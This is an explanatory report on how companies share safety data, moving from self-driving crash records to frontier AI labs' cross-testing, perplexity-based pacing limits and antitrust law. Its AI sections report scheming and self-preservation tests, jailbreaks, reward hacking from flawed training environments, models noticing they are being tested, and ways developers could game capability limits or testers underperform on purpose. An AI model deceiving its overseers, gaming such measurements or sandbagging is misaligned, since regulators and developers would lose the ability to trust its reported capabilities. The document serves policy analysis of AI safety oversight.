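Carmakers have pooled crash data on simpler technology through a partnership with the US government called the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers list which safety equipment each vehicle has, and the government supplies police crash reports from the states. The MITRE Corporation, which also holds the airlines' pooled data, matches the equipment lists to the crash reports and publishes results for the whole group.

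The first large study, in 2022, covered 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers and examined automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. Cars with both this braking and a collision warning ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars with neither. A 2025 study of 98 million vehicles found that the braking had improved, preventing 46 per cent of such crashes in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

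No single carmaker could easily have produced these results, because the researchers needed data on many crashes involving similar cars with and without the equipment. The average itself was useful because the government wanted to know whether this type of equipment was worth having. But it has the same flaw as the five-company average, in that a buyer cannot use it to find out whose brakes work badly.

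Studies of this kind sometimes use another type of crash in place of mileage. Automatic brakes should not affect how often other drivers rear-end a car, so researchers can use those crashes to estimate how much the car was driven. If cars with automatic brakes rear-end others 50 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended, and cars without them do so 100 times, the brakes appear to prevent half of the crashes in which a car rear-ends another.

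However, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that PARTS later used real mileage and found that cars with automatic brakes may also be hit slightly less often. If they were hit 5 per cent less often, the method would show a reduction of 47 per cent instead of 50. The error would probably be larger for a driverless car, because the software controls everything the car does and could affect every type of crash, so researchers need the mileage.

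### Crash reports without the miles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The reports are public, so a company can read about its rivals' crashes without joining a data-sharing group, and no company can opt out of sharing its own. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses these reports to compare the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This comparison needs no mileage data and covers every company that files reports.

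Teoh and colleagues found the reports much harder to use for measuring safety. Their 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies had often reported the same crash several times. The researchers removed two incomplete reports and any incidents that were not really crashes, had happened on private property, or involved a car that a person was driving. They read the remaining 736 reports and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 per cent of the crashes to the police. Nearly all the descriptions had passages blacked out, and companies had withheld some entirely.

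The rules that took effect in June 2025 should help, because their property-damage threshold for reporting crashes is closer to the one for human drivers. But companies still do not have to report how far their cars have driven. Teoh and colleagues counted 89 reportable crashes involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. Without comparable mileage data for all three, nobody can tell from these numbers which company had the safest cars.

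Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that they knew of no other company that had released both detailed mileage and crash data. They want other companies to do the same. Waymo stands to benefit, since it has the longest record and a good one. But a small company that published accurate figures might look dangerous by chance. If its cars had one serious crash in 2 million miles, its observed rate would be more than twice the human average, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from far below that average to many times higher.

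### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Some of the most useful information never appears in the public reports. A car's sensors record the seconds before a crash, and a rival could use that recording to train its own software. To find out why companies rarely share this data, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 for *My Precious Crash Data*. All of them worked with data on crashes and near-crashes, or on related research.

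The interviewees agreed that sharing data would be useful. One complained that companies around San Francisco were repeatedly sending cars down the same streets to collect the same data. The interviewees did not regard privacy as a serious obstacle, because most already blurred people's faces. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that two other barriers mattered more.

A company's data reveal how it works. The events it saves reflect what it considers dangerous, and its labels can expose the design of its software and sensors. The recordings also show where the system fails. One interviewee said that a person lying on the ground was a useful sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. A company that had not thought to search for this could learn it from a rival's files.

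The second barrier is that interviewees saw safety knowledge as something their companies competed on. Finding the few dangerous moments in millions of hours of driving is expensive, and one company employed 600 to 700 people to label its data. An interviewee at another company called the data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem can be the first to sell the solution. Companies also worried about legal responsibility, since many recordings show drivers breaking the law.

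The case for secrecy is stronger than it may look, because companies that had to share every dangerous event they found would have less reason to look for more, as with the carmakers' shared pollution patents. But when a company keeps a discovery private, its rivals may learn of the same danger only by hurting someone. In Cornell's account of the research, *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025), Sandhaus said that once a company has the crash data, it is much easier to train its AI not to repeat the error. The public would therefore benefit if companies shared the data, but its usefulness is also why the owner refuses.

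Sandhaus and colleagues propose that companies share descriptions of dangerous situations without sharing their video. A company could describe a pedestrian stepping out from one side while a car approaches from the other, for example, and others could recreate the situation in a simulator. Kelley reports that the researchers suggest making such cases "exam questions" for every automated car, perhaps in a virtual city run by a federal agency. Companies might volunteer cases that their own cars had already passed. This would give them a reason to contribute, but it would also let them choose cases their rivals were likely to fail and withhold those their own cars had failed.

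The researchers also suggest having universities hold limited datasets and governments help pay to collect them. One interviewee described federated learning, in which companies use their own data to improve a common model without showing that data to each other. This keeps the recordings private, but a regulator could not easily use the finished model to find out what went wrong in a particular crash.

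Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views are across the industry. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, so they may have reached people unusually willing to talk. The interviewees also had a reason to exaggerate the value of their data, since most worked on it. Several believed their own company was ahead in some important respect, and they cannot all have been right about how much they would lose by sharing.

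### Did Cruise's accident hurt the others?

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Companies could share this kind of danger as a scenario. The lesson was that a car should stay where it is after a collision if someone may be underneath it. A competitor could test its own software for the same fault without seeing Cruise's sensor data or code. Cruise changed its software in a recall that November, and the public recall notice gave other companies enough information to check their own cars.

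Cruise's handling of the accident hurt the company at least as much as the accident itself. In its first reports to regulators, Cruise left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports, and it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

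Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise accident and Uber's fatal crash in 2018 were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. There is less evidence that they harmed other companies. Waymo's driverless mileage in Los Angeles grew from 140,000 in 2023 to 5 million in 2024, and California let it expand its paid service five months after the Cruise accident. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, 68 per cent of US drivers said in early 2023 that they were afraid of self-driving cars, and 66 per cent said so a year later, after the Cruise accident.

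Shared reputation therefore seems to have mattered less after Cruise's accident than it did after Three Mile Island. Regulators could treat Waymo differently because they had separate crash reports for each company and because Cruise had withheld information. Waymo also benefited from the disappearance of its main competitor in San Francisco, an advantage the nuclear utilities did not have. Waymo might have grown even faster without the accident, which may also have made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. But the evidence suggests that Cruise suffered most of the harm.

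That weakens one reason for the leading company to help its rivals. It also gives the company a reason to publish its own record, so that the public can distinguish it from a competitor that has an accident. After the IIHS study appeared, Smart Cities Dive quoted Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety offices, as saying that people should judge these vehicles by consistent data over millions of miles. So far, people can do that for only one company.

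### What governments require

The European Union requires companies to get approval before selling a fully automated vehicle. Under rules adopted in 2022, the manufacturer must show how it manages safety, let the authorities test the vehicle, and report serious incidents once it is in use. The rules initially allowed no more than 1,500 cars of each type a year. The EU also requires automated vehicles to carry event data recorders, but Sandhaus and colleagues note that these do not capture details such as the location of a crash or the car's path. This limits their use for turning one company's crash into a test for another company's vehicles.

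Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, which is close to what Cruise did. Special inspectors can investigate crashes to draw lessons for others, without deciding who was to blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, after smaller trials of commercial services.

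The United States has no equivalent federal approval for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the general safety standards, while states such as California issue permits for driverless services. NHTSA relies heavily on the compulsory crash reports to find defects, which it can investigate, and it can order recalls. As of July 2026, no national rule yet required companies to report mileage.

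Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, and separate driverless miles from human-supervised miles. They also want NHTSA to identify one main record for each crash and to stop companies from blacking out entire descriptions. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

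Mileage is commercially sensitive because it shows rivals how fast a company is growing in each city. But Waymo already publishes its mileage for small areas of each city, and has continued to expand. Requiring every company to disclose its mileage would also remove the disadvantage of disclosing first. NHTSA could delay publication by a few months to make the figures less useful to competitors, and researchers could still calculate each company's crash rate.

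## How frontier AI developers test each other's models and share findings

A driverless car's record is weak evidence about a rival's car. An AI model's test result is even weaker evidence about a rival's model, because it may not hold for the same model under different settings. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. The model did worse with step-by-step reasoning on than with it off. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same model family, was among the best on the same tests.

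Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published these findings on 27 August 2025, alongside results for four of its own models. The tests did not cover its newest model, GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month.

Frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, gain most from sharing test methods and warnings about hazards. Any developer can use the same set of questions to measure its model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, may work on several models, and a developer that hears of one can try it on its own model the same day. Test scores and training records for a single model mainly show a rival how far ahead or behind it is.

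### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. These six companies did not include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes.

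| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act autonomously |

Rivals can share information about vulnerabilities and threats fairly easily, because knowing how someone broke into a model does not help a company build a better one. Information about capabilities is more sensitive, because a developer that warns others that its unreleased model has become good at hacking also reveals how far its research has got.

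Much of this information has to stay secret, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. So a start-up outside the Forum may never hear that its model has a flaw the members already know about. The drug companies' consortium, by contrast, could publish its kidney tests for everyone to use.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* covers the agreement's first year. It confirms that members set up and used procedures for sharing, and that they exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

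The update contains no figures, and the Forum has not disclosed how many warnings members shared, which companies sent them, or whether any warning led a developer to fix a flaw. The Forum reports that the information "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer, which would be true whether members shared many warnings or very few. Individual jailbreaks need to stay secret, but the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish the number of warnings and the typical time members took to fix a problem. The nuclear utilities' institute keeps its inspection reports confidential but publishes the industry's average performance.

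Those totals would also show whether some members were free riding. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum mentions no penalty for a member that reads the others' warnings but doesn't report its own flaws.

The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to open more channels to governments. Including more companies would spread warnings further, but each added company could also leak a jailbreak.

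### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which lets customers' software connect to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside their models and would have interfered with the tests.

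OpenAI compared the Claude models with four of its own (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) in four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its standing instructions when a user tries to override them | Perfect scores for guarding a password, the same as o3; slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the instructions |
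| Jailbreaking | Whether the safeguards trained into a model hold | Generally worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Declined to answer up to 70% of the time; low accuracy when they did answer |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall |

The hallucination results depend on whether one counts false answers or the share of answers that are false. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined fewer questions and gave more false answers. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while a second declines 10 and gets 40 of the other 90 wrong. The first gives far fewer false answers, but a larger share of its answers is false (50 per cent against 44).

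Anthropic tested for different problems, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, helping people do harm, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight. A summary of Anthropic's results, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that no model was egregiously misaligned and that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

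Anthropic's finding about o3 is more convincing than the same claim from OpenAI would have been, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to rank a competitor's model above its own. OpenAI had reached similar results internally and welcomed the outside confirmation. It also found some of Anthropic's unfamiliar scenarios useful, including a set on whistleblowing and another called "Bizarre Behavior".

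OpenAI warned readers against treating the results as a ranking, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Some of OpenAI's tests were also biased in Claude's favour, because people had written the prompts while looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude.

Testing a model with attacks chosen because they beat another model can make it look much safer than it is. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10 per cent of all possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. A tester collects 100 attacks that beat the first model and tries them on the second. Only about ten succeed, so the second model looks ten times as safe although the two are equally vulnerable. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well on these tests.

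The results also don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because both companies designed their scenarios to provoke failures. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average scheming rate below 25 per cent, but that figure describes behaviour in these scenarios, and the share of users the models deceive could be far lower.

The two companies remained rivals, and Techzine reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over terms of use. They have since worked together on research methods. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a way to measure which training pressures make undesirable traits more common in a model. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and two research organisations, Apollo and Redwood. This kind of collaboration requires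 less trust than testing each other's models because it mainly involves developing a shared method.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers also agree on how to measure a model's overall ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour.

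A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let *p*₁ be the probability it gave to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ the probability for the second, and so on for *N* tokens. Then:

*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss*

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 80 per cent, its predictions are better, so the loss falls to 0.22 and the perplexity to 1.25.

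Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they use rewards to train the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The measure's attraction is that it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and does not stop being informative once models get nearly every question right, as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also give warning of an ability before anyone has thought to test for it.

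Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic soon reciprocated. On 4 December, its chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each company took a limited risk and could see how the other responded, much as Askell and colleagues recommend.

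The two sets of figures don't yet show which company is ahead, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict the same paragraph equally well, and the sum in the formula comes to 120 for both. If one model splits the paragraph into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses are 1.2 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily build a common dataset for testing every company's models.

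OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure on 30 November. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say in their post what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Whether rivals may lawfully agree on such limits is also disputed.

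### What the loss figures miss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, give the figures behind this objection. The scores they report come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

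| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

A limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent as fast). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the limit led companies to focus entirely on later training.

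Kaplan fears that shift because reinforcement learning can make a model less safe by teaching it to pursue rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments in which a model earns rewards, and it has linked flawed environments to some recent incidents. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, those built on stronger pretraining behaved better. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which could account for some of its good behaviour.

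Safety is also an argument for OpenAI's approach, because better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The evidence on both sides is preliminary, and neither company has shown that limiting one stage of training makes the finished model safer.

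### Why companies might try to look worse

Companies usually benefit from doing well on safety tests, but a limit on a model's abilities gives its developer a reason to do badly on tests of those abilities, or to appear to. US carmakers allegedly did the same with exhaust controls.

Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately crude example of a developer training a capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so a single Z would make its perplexity infinite.

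A less obvious version would be enough to satisfy a limit on loss. Suppose developers agree not to go below a loss of 0.80, and one company's model would otherwise score 0.74. The company trains it to treat one rare symbol as almost impossible. If the symbol makes up one token in a thousand and adds 70 to the total loss each time it appears, the average loss rises to about 0.81. The model now complies and is as useful as before for any task that does not need the symbol.

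An auditor would probably catch that trick by looking at which tokens the model got wrong. Other tricks are harder to judge. 机器之心 lists several that Kaplan describes, such as changing how quickly the model learns near the end of pretraining, or giving it other goals besides predicting the next token. Companies may have good engineering reasons for such changes, so even an honest auditor could struggle to decide which ones count as cheating.

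Customers do not choose a model by its pretraining loss, so a company can spoil that figure with almost no harm to itself. In the terms of Askell and colleagues' model, this raises the payoff from defecting and lowers each company's trust in the others, so an agreement could fail even if most companies were honest.

A related proposal would restrict how much computing power companies devote to making AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set a useful standard for defining that work. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that lets reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify an activity. They would accept a definition that covers some harmless work if it let less of the important work escape.

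A measure can also stop working without anyone cheating. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model partly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that level, including some of the most capable, because better methods had reduced the computing power needed. The company has called for a threshold one-tenth as high.

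Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: the finished model's general capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability score is harder to fake because a company that wants a lower one must either make its product worse or lie about it.

The score can still be gamed, because it depends on how hard the tester tries to get the best from a model. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the three-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 (179.4) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) may partly reflect the settings. If a limit applied to the score, a developer could comply by testing its own model with less effort.

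Larsen and colleagues would still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since people would probably notice blatant gaming and could improve the rules. They worry more that companies would keep finding better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised the same problem.

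### Testers who do not sell a rival model

To check a perplexity figure properly, an auditor would have to read a company's training code and examine its data. Developers are unlikely to show these to a competitor. They might show them to the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test advanced models and do not compete with developers.

A single tester also needs fewer agreements. If five companies tested one another, they would need ten agreements between pairs and twenty sets of tests, while an institute would need five of each. The institute could test every model under the same conditions and choose its attacks from those tried on all five, which would remove the bias in OpenAI's replayed prompts. If it found the same weakness in three models, it could warn all five companies without identifying the three, as MITRE does when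 it shows airlines their pooled safety data.

Because government institutes are neutral, they can more easily test models before release. In 2024 the UK and US AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models the following year, they used only models that had already been released.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic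 had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. This arrangement let METR share its conclusions without giving rivals the confidential information, but neither rivals nor the public could check the reasoning.

Government testers also have weaknesses. The 2024 tests were voluntary, so the companies decided what access to give. A tester who cannot switch off a model's safety filters may conclude that the model is harmless, but determined users may later get past the filters. Government testers also usually know less than the developer about how to get the most out of its model. A government that wants its own country's companies to win, or that buys their models, is not entirely neutral.

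Closer access could reduce some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

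Rivals could still devise tests that the other company had not thought of, which was their best contribution in 2025. An institute could run OpenAI's jailbreaks on an unreleased Claude model and Anthropic's misuse scenarios on an unreleased GPT model, and neither company would have to give the other access to its model.

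## The 2026 dispute over antitrust protection for AI safety cooperation

Testing through a government institute raises few antitrust questions, because each developer deals with the institute rather than with its rivals. But developers may want to respond to a danger together, for example by shutting out the same attacker or holding back similar models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI said it did not need a waiver. Within a week, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), accusing them of agreeing to slow down.

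### Does antitrust law keep the companies apart?

The clearest evidence that it does concerns *distillation*, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. The copy can gain much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost, but it does not reliably inherit the safeguards. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of a bill on the subject, describes how Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

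That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass for an ordinary busy customer's. The pattern is visible only across many accounts, and a copier can hide it further by spreading the work over several companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists information that companies could usefully compare, including account details, network origins and "hashed" prompts. Hashing turns a text into a short code, so two companies could tell that they had received the same prompt without showing each other what their customers wrote.

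Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also said that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months.

The companies did cooperate on detection. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three were sharing information through the Forum to spot attempts at copying. Just Security's claim that US companies are not working together to stop copying is therefore too strong. But it makes sense that they would go no further than detection, which only requires them to exchange technical facts. A joint countermeasure might mean refusing the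 same customers, which resembles a boycott, or keeping new models from the public, which resembles an output restriction.

Just Security concedes that rivalry could also explain why the companies hold back. SpaceXAI has not joined the Forum, although antitrust law did not stop six of its competitors from joining. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's report on its research to avoid helping other developers, and an antitrust exemption would not have changed that decision. Lawyers also disagree about how restrictive the law is. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

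Rivalry does not explain the distillation case very well, though, because every company whose model is being copied would gain from stopping the copiers. The evidence for the legal explanation comes mostly from people with a stake in it. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, and the Just Security article was written by members of an institute that advised the bill's sponsors on drafting it. The article reports that developers' employees often blame in-house lawyers for the lack of cooperation, but they do so off the record, so nobody can check.

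On this evidence, antitrust law probably deters joint countermeasures and agreements to delay. It has much less to do with the companies' reluctance to show one another unreleased models, which they have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

### Sharing a warning, adopting a test, agreeing to wait

The legal risk depends mainly on how far an agreement limits what each company may sell.

| What the companies do | Example | Legal risk |
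|---|---|---|
| Share findings | One company warns the others about a jailbreak | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Adopt a common test | All measure in the same way whether a model helps to make a pathogen | Low to moderate, depending on what follows from a bad result |
| Agree to delay | None will release a model above a certain score for six months | High, and possibly illegal per se |

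The details can move an agreement up this scale. A company that warns its rivals that "our March model can find flaws in banking software" also reveals when it plans its next launch. A common test becomes an agreement to delay if the companies promise one another not to sell any model that fails it.

Coordination also matters most when companies delay a release. Anthropic first released a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, only to trusted partners. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and two of them restrict access in this way for six months. If the third sells its model to everyone after one month, copiers can learn from it, and the other two lose five more months of sales without any benefit.

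Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally risky. Companies need to know what triggers the pause, how to verify that the others have stopped, and what happens to one that cheats. Written answers to those questions would prove in court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. A vague public appeal is legally much safer but achieves very little. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause training for six months, and no developer did.

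### Why safety is a weak defence

Companies accused of illegally delaying a dangerous model would naturally reply that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from bidding against one another on price, and the society argued that such competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

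Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry could not overrule that choice because it considered competition harmful in its own case. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether low-priced engineering was dangerous. This principle applies under the rule of reason as well as the per se rule, because a court applying the former weighs an agreement's benefits *to competition*.

Suppose a two-month delay costs subscribers $50 million and prevents accidents that would have cost other people $500 million. An economist would probably recommend the delay, but a court that followed *Professional Engineers* strictly would count the $50 million and might ignore the $500 million.

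Companies are in a stronger legal position if the safety benefit also helps competition. A shared safety test lets buyers compare models, which gives each developer a reason to make a safer one. It might also persuade cautious customers, such as hospitals, to buy AI at all. An agreement to delay a product has no comparable benefit unless the companies can show that nobody would buy it without the delay.

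Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI differently because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The scale of the harm distinguishes AI from engineering, but the second point is less convincing, since people who drive across a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either. Courts may also worry that allowing safety to justify harm to competition would invite arguments based on many other social goals, as one respondent warned in *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 survey of antitrust experts.

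### What existing law offers

US law already provides several ways to reduce the risk of working with competitors. None of them clearly protects an agreement to delay.

| Tool | What it offers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | The enforcers' general view of joint work | Withdrawn in December 2024; inquiry into a replacement opened in February 2026 |
| Justice Department review letter | The Department's view of one specific plan | Available, but often takes months |
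| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason and lower damages for joint research | In force; excludes output restrictions |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exemption for sharing information on cyber threats | Dependent on temporary extensions; does not cover most AI hazards |

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for joint work that was unlikely to harm competition. The agencies later withdrew the guidelines because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). Several organisations, including the research institute RAND, have used the new inquiry to ask for guidance on AI. In November, most of the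 Chamber's experts still said they would welcome such guidance.

Companies would learn federal enforcers' views from new guidelines, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue them. Agencies can also withdraw guidelines, as they did in 2024.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter on how the antitrust laws would apply to it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Either procedure can take several months, which is too slow for warning a rival about a jailbreak that criminals are already using. The delay matters less for a standing arrangement, such as a yearly round of mutual testing, which the companies could submit for review well before they begin. One of the Chamber's experts suggested that prompt answers might both reassure companies and set limits.

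Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to encourage joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason. If the companies have notified the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, rather than three times that amount.

Suppose a court finds that a joint testing programme harmed competition and cost customers $100 million. The customers could normally recover $300 million, but only $100 million if the companies had notified the antitrust authorities of the programme. If the companies had estimated a 2 per cent chance of losing such a case, notifying the authorities would have cut their expected damages from $6 million to $2 million.

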